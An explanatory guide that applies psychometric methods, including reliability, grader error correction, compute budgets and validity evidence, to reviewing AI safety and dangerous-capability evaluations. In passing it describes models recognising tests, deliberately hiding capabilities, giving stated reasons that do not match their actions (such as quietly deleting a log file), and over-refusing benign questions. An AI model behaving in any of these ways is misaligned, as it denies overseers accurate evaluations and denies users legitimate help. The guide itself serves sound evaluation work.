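Psychological tests often have two manuals, both the publisher's responsibility: a user's guide for giving and interpreting the test, and a technical manual on its construction and research. For an AI evaluation, the test's makers usually write a paper about the tasks and scoring, and the model's developer writes a report about elicitation, computing budget and the decision. Neither can write the full documentation alone, because the makers can't know what budget a developer will use next year and the developer may not know who checked the answer key.

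The Virology Capabilities Test shows how information gets lost between a test's documentation and a report of its results. SecureBio published its recommended format after OpenAI's report on o3 had come out, so OpenAI could not have warned readers that it had departed from that format. OpenAI had also used a slightly different set of questions from the final one. Someone who later read both documents would have found a score of 59% in OpenAI's report and a harder test in SecureBio's documentation. A change log from SecureBio could have shown how the two versions differed.

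A private test may have no paper, in which case the model report is its whole manual and the developer is responsible for all ten parts. For example, the Opus 4 report describes a set of 33 biological weapons questions that outsiders cannot see. Reed and colleagues could not tell from the report whether the questions test factual knowledge or reasoning and planning.

Sometimes a third document exists. SecureBio has published reports, independently of the developers, on models it tested before release, such as GPT-5.5. These reports can include details missing from a model report, but they describe SecureBio's runs, and the developer may have used different settings.

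For each of the ten parts, the reviewer should note which document covers it, who wrote that document and which version of the test it describes. If a part is missing, the reviewer should state who has to supply it. If two documents conflict, for example about the number of questions, the reviewer should ask both parties and rate that part 0 until one of them corrects the documentation.

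## Checking precision: repeated runs, graders and elicitation

After learning what the test is for and how it works, the reviewer checks how much a score would change if someone repeated the evaluation with similar tasks, another grader or a larger computing budget. Few of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues coded examined this, so the reviewer will often have to estimate it from the task-by-task records.

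### Why a reliability coefficient can mislead

Reliability, the share of score variation that is not error, depends on who takes the test. The reading test from the first section had a reliability of 0.84 among pupils whose scores had a standard deviation of 6 points. At a selective school where the standard deviation was only 3 points and the standard error was still 2.4, the reliability would fall to 1 − 2.4²/3² = 0.36. It would fall because the pupils are more alike, even though the test measures each of them as precisely as before.

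AI evaluators often compare about a dozen leading models with similar scores. If each score has a standard error of 2 points and the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the reliability is again 0.36. Adding some old models that fail almost every task might raise the standard deviation to 20 and the reliability to 0.99. A developer can't learn from either reliability figure how precise its own model's score is, and the test's makers could get a high coefficient just by choosing a varied comparison group.

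The coefficient cannot be calculated when a model always gives the same answer. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026), people and models answered the same four rating questions. Under one condition, the coefficient for consistency between the questions was 0.93 for people but 0.64 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose answers hardly varied. Under another, Claude gave every question the top rating in all 210 trials, so the coefficient was undefined. A reviewer who applied the usual minimum values would mark the questions down because the model's answers were so steady.

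A dozen models are also too few to estimate a coefficient well. If 12 independent models take a test twice and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.84, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.51 to 0.95. Models that share training data or a developer are not independent, which makes the estimate even less certain. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a coefficient of 0.56 over eight models but counts only about five separate training lineages among them.

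A reviewer should ask for standard errors, because a standard error applies to a single model and the reviewer can compare it directly with the distance between that model's score and a cut score.

### Related tasks and repeated runs

Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 independent hacking tasks. The standard error of its success rate is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 70%.

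Tasks are often not independent, because writing five variants of one task is cheaper than inventing five tasks. If the 100 tasks come in 20 families of five, and results within a family correlate at 0.5, the variance grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The standard error becomes 4.9 × √3 = 8.5 points, and the interval widens to 43–77%. The 100 tasks contain as much information as 33 independent ones. If the developer's cut score is 50%, the model's score is about two standard errors above it by the first calculation but only 1.2 by the second. A reviewer who does not know the correlation can average the results within each family and calculate the standard error from the 20 averages.

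The standard error also depends on what the score is supposed to represent. NIST's publication on statistics distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, as ExecutiveGov reports. Suppose the 100 tasks are independent again, and the model always solves 50 of them, never solves 30, and solves the other 20 half of the time. The standard errors, in percentage points, are:

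| Claim about | One run per task | Five runs per task | Unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 2.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Tasks like these | 4.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |

More runs soon give a precise estimate of how well the model does on the tasks in the evaluation, but little information about how it would do on others. A dangerous-capability evaluation usually needs to support conclusions about those other tasks too, since real attackers choose their own targets. Its makers have to add tasks to support those broader conclusions.

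Repeated runs are much easier to get with AI models than with people. A pupil who retakes a reading test a week later may remember the passage or have become a better reader, so psychologists can only approximate a true repetition. A model can start from the same state as often as the budget allows. The reviewer should confirm that it does, because saved memory, leftover files or a silent update by the provider would change the test. UK AISI offers a free tool, optstop, that keeps running tasks until an estimate is precise or stable enough.

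Evaluators still need repeated runs at "temperature zero", a setting that makes a model choose the most probable next word each time, though some run the model only once. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy at this setting varied between runs, with standard deviations of up to nine points. When the setting does give identical answers, it hides variation that users at normal settings will encounter.

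### When nothing goes wrong in 50 trials

An alignment evaluation may find no bad behaviour at all. The formula used above then gives a standard error of zero, which is plainly wrong. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result very unlikely. If a model misbehaves at a rate p, the chance of 50 clean independent trials is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance falls to 5% at

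p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) = 0.058

Zero failures in 50 trials allow a true failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence, or about one in 17. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 trials without a failure, and ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995. Even a 0.1% rate would mean about a thousand failures in a million uses.

The trials also have to be independent. If the 50 trials are ten runs of each of five scenarios, and the scenario determines whether the model misbehaves, the evaluators effectively have five trials, and the upper limit is 45%. The calculation also assumes that the grader catches every failure. If the grader catches only 90% of them, the limit for 50 independent trials rises from 5.8% to 6.5%.

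### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average success rate can hide how often a model fails at something it can do. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and the variants in a family.

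Part of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also built each family from a question that at least one of five models had got wrong in four tries, so the 86% does not describe easy questions in general. But the result shows that a model can score 97% and still answer inconsistently. Agents have the same problem. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation* reports that their accuracy rose steadily over 24 months of model development, while their reliability improved only a little.

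The reviewer has to decide which figure fits the use. An agent that handles patient records has to behave well every time, whereas an attacker may need only one success. If a model exploits a flaw in 20% of independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer who reports only the 20% greatly understates the danger to a company whose network can be attacked repeatedly.

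The families resemble what psychologists call *alternate forms*, versions of a test with different questions that measure the same construct and are equally hard. Psychologists use them partly so that people retaking a test can't rely on remembered answers. Models don't remember earlier runs, but alternate forms still show how far a score depends on the particular wording. A reviewer of the hacking test could change the file names, the order of the instructions and the layout of the target system. As with human tests, someone would have to check that the new tasks are as hard as the originals.

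### Separating the sources of variation

Tasks and runs are not the only reasons why a score might have come out differently. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, splits the variation in scores into *variance components*, one for each source and for combinations of sources. For an AI evaluation the main ones are:

| Source | Example | What reduces its effect |
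|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Another set of tasks would have been easier | More tasks, from more families |
| Runs | The agent happened to try the right approach first | More runs per task |
| Graders | One grader is stricter than another | More graders, or correction against human judgements |
| Tasks combined with graders | Two equally strict graders disagree about particular answers | More graders and more tasks |
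| Elicitation | A larger budget would have let the agent finish | Testing several set-ups and reporting each |

Leaving elicitation aside, the standard error (SE) of an average score over N tasks, with R runs per task and G graders who score every run, is roughly:

SE² = V(task)/N + V(run)/(N × R) + V(grader)/G + V(task × grader)/(N × G)

V is the variance from each source. N does not appear under V(grader), so adding tasks never reduces the error from a grader who is too strict or too lenient. Suppose tasks and runs give a standard error of 4.9 points with 100 tasks, graders' strictness has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the last term is negligible. With one grader, the full standard error is √(4.9² + 4²) = 6.3 points. Using four graders reduces it to 5.3. With 10,000 tasks and one grader, it is 4.0, though a calculation that ignored the grader would give 0.5.

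Messing measured these components on AILuminate, the safety benchmark from MLCommons (with which he is affiliated), using three models as graders. Differences in the graders' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the error variance, and their disagreements about particular items for another 16.7%. Prompt wording on its own contributed less than 0.5%. The usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small in this application and another on political ideology. Using three graders and three prompts instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with eight repetitions and five prompts would cost 120 times as much and cut the error by only 5% more.

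These percentages are rough because they come from only 36 prompts, four tested models and three graders. They also don't carry over to other kinds of test. On MMLU, which uses a fixed answer key instead of graders, Messing found that differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. A small pilot in which every grader scores the same answers, under several prompts, would show what causes the variation in a given evaluation.

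Test makers often report only that a grader gives the same scores when it rereads the same answers. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) shows that this is not enough, using simulated ratings of language learners' emails. Each combination of model and prompt gave very consistent scores when rerun (coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94), but the coefficient fell to 0.74 when other acceptable models and prompts counted as possible graders. Kishore also warns that a new prompt must keep the same scoring criteria, since adding a criterion makes it a different test.

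A test's makers can avoid this variation by always using the same grader, as MLCommons has done since version 1.2 of AILuminate. This makes scores easier to compare, but they then measure what that grader classifies as safe. If the grader is too lenient, it will usually be too lenient for every model.

### Grader errors and agreement with people

Even a small grader error rate matters when bad behaviour is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts (records of individual runs) are bad, and the grader catches 90% of these (its *sensitivity*) but wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. It flags 90 bad transcripts and 198 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The reported rate is then 2.9% when the true rate is 1%, and about two thirds of the flags are wrong.

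*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a correction that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Here that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate. In practice, nobody knows the grader's error rates exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates them from a separate calibration set and gives a confidence interval for the corrected score. The interval can be very wide. If a reviewer has 200 harmless transcripts and the grader flags four, the estimated false-positive rate is 2% with a standard error of 1 point. The corrected rate of bad transcripts would be 2.1% if the true false-positive rate were 1%, and negative if it were 3%.

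A grader may also make more errors on one model's answers than on another's. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two models grade answers to exam questions by two smaller models. Fiedler measured the graders' quality as sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, which is 0 for a useless grader, 1 for a perfect one and 0.88 in the example above. It ranged from 0.09 to 0.67. In biology, one grader reached 0.53 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.18 on Gemma 3's. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with the same error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. A reviewer should therefore ask for a grader's error rates on each model tested.

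Comparing model graders with people is the part of this work that transfers most directly from psychology, where two raters often score the same answers independently. Two experts could score the same transcripts without seeing each other's judgements or the grader's. Their agreement with each other shows how clear the scoring rules are and how much agreement it is reasonable to expect from a model grader.

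The experts should read many of the flagged transcripts, a random sample of the others, and a set of known bad examples to see how many the grader misses. Random sampling alone would work badly, because 200 random transcripts would contain about two bad ones.

In Messing's recent work on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, using the variance components to design the grading raised agreement with the voters by 5.5 percentage points. But voters express preferences, and a grader that predicts these well may still fail to flag a transcript in which an agent quietly deletes a log file. His AILuminate analysis measures how much graders disagree with each other, but he notes that finding the most accurate one requires known answers or human labels.

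High agreement between model and human graders can also hide a bias. Kishore built one into the simulated ratings by making the model graders, but not the human ones, reward longer answers. The combined model scores still correlated at 0.88 with the human average and had almost the same mean. The bias appeared only when Kishore compared the gap between model and human scores with the length of the answers. In a safety evaluation, a model grader might treat long, apologetic answers as safer, so a reviewer should check whether the grader's disagreements with people depend on length, tone or language.

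### How computing limits change measured capability

Poor prompts, missing tools or a small budget usually make a model look less capable than it is. Unlike the other sources of variation, this elicitation error mostly goes one way, so averaging over more runs with the same setup does not remove it.

In 2026, UK AISI studied the effect of computing budgets on seven benchmarks and up to 12 models, with five runs per task in each condition. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, raised the limits on tokens, the word-sized pieces of text that models read and write. They also let models submit new answers repeatedly. On the five benchmarks outside cybersecurity, the average gains beyond the usual published budgets were:

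| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

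The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 tasks, and the two large gains varied widely between models. The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro were small partly because the budgets were already large. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises the research, reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, the usual budget was small and every model stopped improving within it.

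The effect was large on hacking tasks. About 8% of the tasks in UK AISI's suite were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. UK AISI also estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with 80% reliability. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. The trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. A fixed budget can therefore understate both what a model can do and how fast models are improving.

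A reviewer can check whether a token budget was large enough by looking at how fast the score was still rising when the runs stopped. McFadyen and colleagues divide the gain from the last doubling of the budget by log₁₀(2), or 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase. If a model solves 70% of tasks with 25 million tokens and 73% with 50 million, it is gaining about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. They treat a gain below 1 point as weak growth. On the hacking suite, all ten models were still gaining more than 1 point per tenfold increase at 50 million tokens.

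The rules for resubmitting answers need similar attention. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 when they did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any submission was correct. That rule is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can see whether an exploit works. But it would overstate how much a model helps a novice if the model suggests ten laboratory protocols and the novice cannot tell which one is correct.

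McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent set-up and did not tune it to each benchmark, so even the largest budgets in the study give only a lower limit on a model's capability. A larger budget also will not reveal an ability that a model deliberately hides. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, a reviewer can accept that the model is at least as capable as the score indicates, but not that it lacks the capability.

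The reported result therefore has to include the budget and set-up. For example, UK AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an 80% chance of completing cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. It specifies that this estimate applies to its own set-up, a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and tasks similar to those in its suite.

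## Checking whether scores mean what is claimed

A score can stay the same in every run and still measure the wrong thing. Children who answer the reading test from general knowledge will do so again next week, so retesting them would not reveal the problem. A reviewer needs validity evidence to find it.

### Validity belongs to an interpretation

Psychologists used to judge a test mainly by whether experts approved of its content or whether its scores correlated with some outcome. These methods are hard to apply to an attribute like anxiety, which no single outcome defines. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the term "construct" for such attributes and argued that testers should check scores against a theory of the construct. If a questionnaire measures anxiety, for example, scores should rise before an exam, fall after effective treatment and have little to do with vocabulary.

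Samuel Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), argued that validity is a property of what scores mean, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the test takers and the setting as well as the questions. Sireci and Benítez (2023) note in *Evidence for Test Validation* that the professional Standards take the same view. Each use of a test therefore needs its own evidence. A reviewer of a hacking test might find that a high score supports the claim that an agent can break into web applications, but that a low score does not support the claim that it is harmless.

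Messick describes two main threats to such conclusions. In *construct underrepresentation*, the test leaves out part of the construct, as when a hacking test covers only web applications. In *construct-irrelevant variance*, something other than the construct affects the scores. This can make tasks too hard, for example when an agent knows how to attack a system but the test's file viewer crashes, or too easy if the model's training data contained the solutions.

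### Kane's chain of inferences

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, made this view easier to apply. In his argument-based approach, the people who rely on a score write down every inference between the score and their decision, with the assumption behind each, and then look hardest at the weakest ones. Consider a model that solves 3 of the 30 tasks on attacking power plant control software. Its developer decides to release it without extra safeguards. The argument has four links:

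| From | To | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed score: 3 of 30 | Expected score on all such tasks: about 10% | The 30 tasks are a large enough and fair sample | All 30 tasks involve one manufacturer's software |
| Expected score | Capability: the model is poor at attacking such software | The model had enough tools and computing, did its best, and needed this skill and little else | With ten times the budget, it solves 15 tasks |
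| Capability | Real-world harm: the model would not help anyone cause a blackout | Attackers would need the model to do what the tasks require | Skilled attackers need help with only one step, and the model is good at that step |
| Real-world harm | Decision: release without extra safeguards | The remaining risk is acceptable, and the developer can react if the estimate was wrong | The developer publishes the model's weights and can't take them back |

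Strong evidence for one link does not make up for weak evidence for another. Adding 300 tasks, for example, would strengthen the first link but not the third. Even if a reviewer is 90% sure of each link, the chance that all four hold is only about 66% (0.9⁴), assuming the doubts are independent.

For an alignment evaluation, the second link is the inference from behaviour in the test to a tendency, and the third is the assumption that the model will behave the same way in use. That assumption may not hold if the model can recognise a test.

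### Borsboom's objection

The psychometrician Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected much of this approach in 2004. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) explains Borsboom's view that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if and only if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. On this view, correlations cannot make a test valid if the attribute does not exist, and whether a developer should release a model because of a score is a separate question from validity.

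Borsboom's condition is hard to check in people, since nobody can remove a child's reading ability and repeat the test. Engineers can do something close to this with a model. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) compares ordinary models with "abliterated" ones, which have had their tendency to refuse removed, and small models with large ones. A rating of how concerning a model's behaviour was differed a lot between the ordinary and abliterated models. A rating of how realistic the scenario was varied with model size but not with abliteration, so it would be useless as a safety score. This kind of experiment is a good minimum check, but it can't show that a score detects the much subtler differences between two commercial models.

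One reply to Borsboom is that a useful score need not reflect a single attribute. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* mentions the Apgar score, which combines five signs of a newborn's condition that need not correlate. A safety score could be a useful tally in the same way, but nobody should then describe it as the strength of one tendency.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use* (2015), Cizek agrees with Borsboom that meaning and use need separate judgements. Strong evidence that an exam measures biology does not show that schools should refuse a diploma to everyone who fails it. But schools would be reckless to use the exam for diplomas without knowing what it measures. Reviewers of AI evaluations can likewise judge what a score means first and the decision based on it second, whichever definition of validity they prefer.

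### Five sources of evidence

The Standards list five sources of validity evidence. Each applies to both kinds of safety evaluation, but in different ways:

| Source | Capability evaluation | Alignment evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Test content | Experts confirm that the tasks cover the steps that are hard for an attacker | The scenarios resemble situations in which the behaviour would do damage |
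| Response processes | The model succeeds through the relevant skill and fails for lack of it | The model understands the situation, for example that a statement it makes is false |
| Internal structure | Tasks that supposedly need the same skill are hard for the same models | Scenarios that supposedly reveal one tendency do so in the same models |
| Relations to other variables | Scores go with success at real work, or with how much the model helps people | Scores go with behaviour in use and don't merely follow general capability |
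| Consequences | Decisions based on the scores lead to suitable safeguards | Attempts to improve the score don't create new problems |

Messick does not require all five. If one kind of study is impossible, other evidence can carry more weight, as long as the whole argument remains convincing.

### Test content

The usual way to check a test's content is to ask experts about each question. Sireci and Benítez describe a reading test for adults. Its developers had teachers rate, from 1 to 6, how well each question measured its objective. About 73% of the questions had a median rating of at least 4, and the developers marked the rest for revision or removal. Virologists or security engineers could rate the tasks in a dangerous-capability evaluation the same way.

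They should also look for missing tasks, because AI researchers often build tests from whatever material is at hand. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a finding by Bean and colleagues that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience samples. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) notes that tests built from figures in scientific papers may lack the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI therefore wrote 100 tasks on interpreting raw data from routine experiments. The same gap would matter in a biosecurity test, because a novice attacker would presumably see many failed experiments.

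For an alignment evaluation, the experts would compare its scenarios with actual deployments. If a company's agents work in large code repositories for hours, ten-line stories about a dishonest accountant cover little of what those agents might do.

### Response processes

Psychologists often interview people about how they arrived at their answers. In a study that Sireci and Benítez describe, Spanish and Dutch people rated how important family was to them. The Spanish participants included their wider family, but the Dutch participants thought mainly of their household, because the Dutch word *gezin* means the nuclear family. The researchers could not have learned this from the ratings alone.

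Such interviews are slow and expensive. An AI evaluation produces a transcript of every run at no extra cost, and a reviewer can search thousands of them for crashed tools, lucky guesses or copied solutions.

Reviewers should be more cautious with a model's written reasoning than with the record of its actions. A model can write a justification that doesn't match how it reached its answer, or that omits a hint that determined the answer. A reviewer should treat the written reason as a hypothesis and test it. If an agent deletes a log file and writes that it needed disk space, the reviewer can repeat the run with plenty of disk space. If the agent still deletes the file, the stated reason was at best incomplete.

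*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth author, 2026) shows how much process evidence can change a conclusion. It reanalyses a 2025 trial in which 77 novices used AI models for laboratory work. In one task, participants had to choose DNA fragments on a computer and then join them by hand. According to the original records, 56 people had requested the right fragments but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that most lacked manual skill.

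The laboratory notebooks, however, showed that many people had requested several fragments and then used the wrong ones, or used the wrong method. Only 29 had made a last attempt that could have worked, so the success rate at the manual stage may have been as high as 12 in 29 (41%), rather than 12 in 56 (21%). The transcripts showed that the models had often given wrong advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the low success rate is a poor guide to what novices could do now.

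### Internal structure

If one tendency determines how models respond to a set of prompts, a single number for each model and the difficulty of each prompt should predict the responses well. Stewart and colleagues tested this on HarmBench, which contains 400 prompts designed to elicit harmful behaviour. They took the results of 81 models on 398 of the prompts, hid a fifth of those results and tried to predict them.

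Their standard statistical model, with one number per AI model, gave the actual result an average probability of about 63% (the geometric mean implied by their log-loss of 0.470). A more flexible one-number version reached 72%. A version with three numbers, one each for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, reached 77%. The gain over the best one-number version is moderate, but the three-number version also did better on measures that penalise complexity. HarmBench therefore doesn't seem to measure a single tendency to refuse harmful requests.

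This matters when people compare models. One model could refuse all 298 harmful requests but comply with all 100 requests for copyrighted text. Another could refuse all the copyright requests but comply with 100 of the harmful ones. Both would score 75%, though hardly anyone would consider them equally safe.

Averaging several benchmarks makes the problem worse. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyses the results of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds that three factors describe them better than one. One factor includes both TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and the refusal benchmark Do-Not-Answer. This factor is almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how strictly a model refuses.

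Capability evaluations tend to have the opposite problem. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on different tasks can correlate even when the tasks don't require the same specific skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a dominant factor in benchmark scores that appears to reflect model size, and proposes a statistical method that accounts for size separately. Strong correlations among a developer's virology tasks therefore don't show that the tasks measure virology. The reviewer should ask whether they correlate just as strongly with chemistry or law tasks.

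### Safetywashing

An alignment evaluation should measure something other than general capability. If its score rises whenever a developer trains a larger model, the developer can present ordinary progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this could happen:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, including tests of maths, medicine and common sense.
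2. They combined these into one capability score for each model, using the single dimension on which the models differed most. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation.
3. They calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A higher safety score always meant a safer model.

A correlation of 1 would mean that the most capable models are also the safest, in exactly the same order. These are some of the results:

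| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | It answers helpfully in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | −0.31 |
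| MACHIAVELLI | It avoids harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | It lacks hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. More capable models knew more about ethics but were more sycophantic, so testing what a model knows about good behaviour is a poor substitute for testing how it behaves.

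The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark. Ren and colleagues included Chatbot Arena and GPQA, a science exam that researchers had used to study how to supervise very capable models. Without such tests, the share would be lower. A high correlation with capability also does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. More capable models may be safer in some respects, or the developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. A low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good, since random scores would also correlate weakly with capability.

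Scores on a dangerous-capability evaluation are likely to correlate strongly with general capability. A model that knows more biology will usually also know more dangerous biology, which is why the WMDP result is so negative. A reviewer should still ask whether the test adds anything to a general science score.

### What later studies found

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* supports the concern with results from 53 newer and older models. Rankings on benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with rankings on capability benchmarks than with each other. Whether two benchmarks both used an AI grader predicted their similarity better than whether they were meant to measure the same thing.

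The bias test BBQ shows how much the choice of score can matter. Ren and colleagues found a correlation with capability of 0.77 for questions whose text contains the answer, but −0.37 for ambiguous questions. In the later study, overall accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias tests. Yet overall accuracy is often the only bias result companies report when they release a model.

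Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar split in R-Judge, which asks models to judge whether records of agents' actions are unsafe. Models' average accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with their scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, but the share of safe records they correctly judged safe correlated with MMLU at only 0.16. R-Judge's headline score also has a more basic flaw. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models.

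Wang and colleagues also show that a correlation over a handful of models can mislead. The correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful tasks, was −0.64 with seven models but 0.02 with 18.

More encouragingly, AgentHarm correlated at 0.72 with a separate test of resistance to jailbreaks, even after Wang and colleagues adjusted for general knowledge. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so their scores should agree. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* reports that validity evidence held up for concrete kinds of harm but failed substantially for categories that depend on norms or context. A reviewer can therefore expect stronger validity evidence for a test of bomb-making requests than for a test of "inappropriate" advice.

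### A laboratory trial as criterion evidence

For a biology test, the best available criterion evidence would show that models with higher scores help people more in a real laboratory. In 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

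The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models' safety classifiers were off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI. The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

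Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet group. In cell culture, the easiest task, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeded (P = 0.059). The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

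These results are stronger evidence against a very large benefit than against a moderate one. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

### What the trial implies for question-based tests

One of the models in the trial, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI evaluation organisation whose researcher helped run the trial. So a model can beat experts on a written test without making novices much more successful. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices, unlike the experts who write the tests' precise questions, may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer. They also suggest that the novices may have used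 the models poorly, since 40% of them never uploaded an image.

The gap seems to lie mainly between computer-based tasks and laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI access raised novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks from about 5% to over 17%. But the notebooks that Rodriguez and colleagues reread show that bad advice on the screen caused part of the failure in the laboratory.

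Inexperience may not keep novices from causing harm. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They work at SecureBio, which has an interest in demand for its biosecurity tests, but the trial's cell culture results fit their argument, since more than half of the novices managed that task without any AI.

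The trial also can't validate any particular test, because the AI group could use all the models together and the result is a single data point. Researchers would have to give separate groups models with different virology scores and compare the groups' success to find out whether the score predicts how much a model helps novices. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million and notes that most of it was fixed, so adding more models would be relatively easy. A METR researcher proposes about two trials a year to check the faster written tests. Until such results exist, a reviewer should accept a high virology score as evidence that a model can answer virology questions, and ask for separate evidence that this ability helps novices.

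Alignment evaluations also need outside evidence. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares what models report about themselves with ratings of 2,500 of their responses. People rated a sample of 300, because AI graders might share the tested models' biases. The self-reports did not match the behaviour well, so a model describing itself as honest on a questionnaire is weak evidence that it is honest. Records of what models do in ordinary use would be an even better criterion, but outside reviewers rarely have them.

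### Consequences

The fifth source is what happens when people use a test. For example, a developer that trains a model to refuse more harmful requests may also make it refuse a nurse's question about overdoses. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* finds that models with higher refusal scores tend to do worse on tests of unnecessary refusal. This correlation is a good reason to report the two scores together, though it doesn't show that the benchmarks caused the problem.

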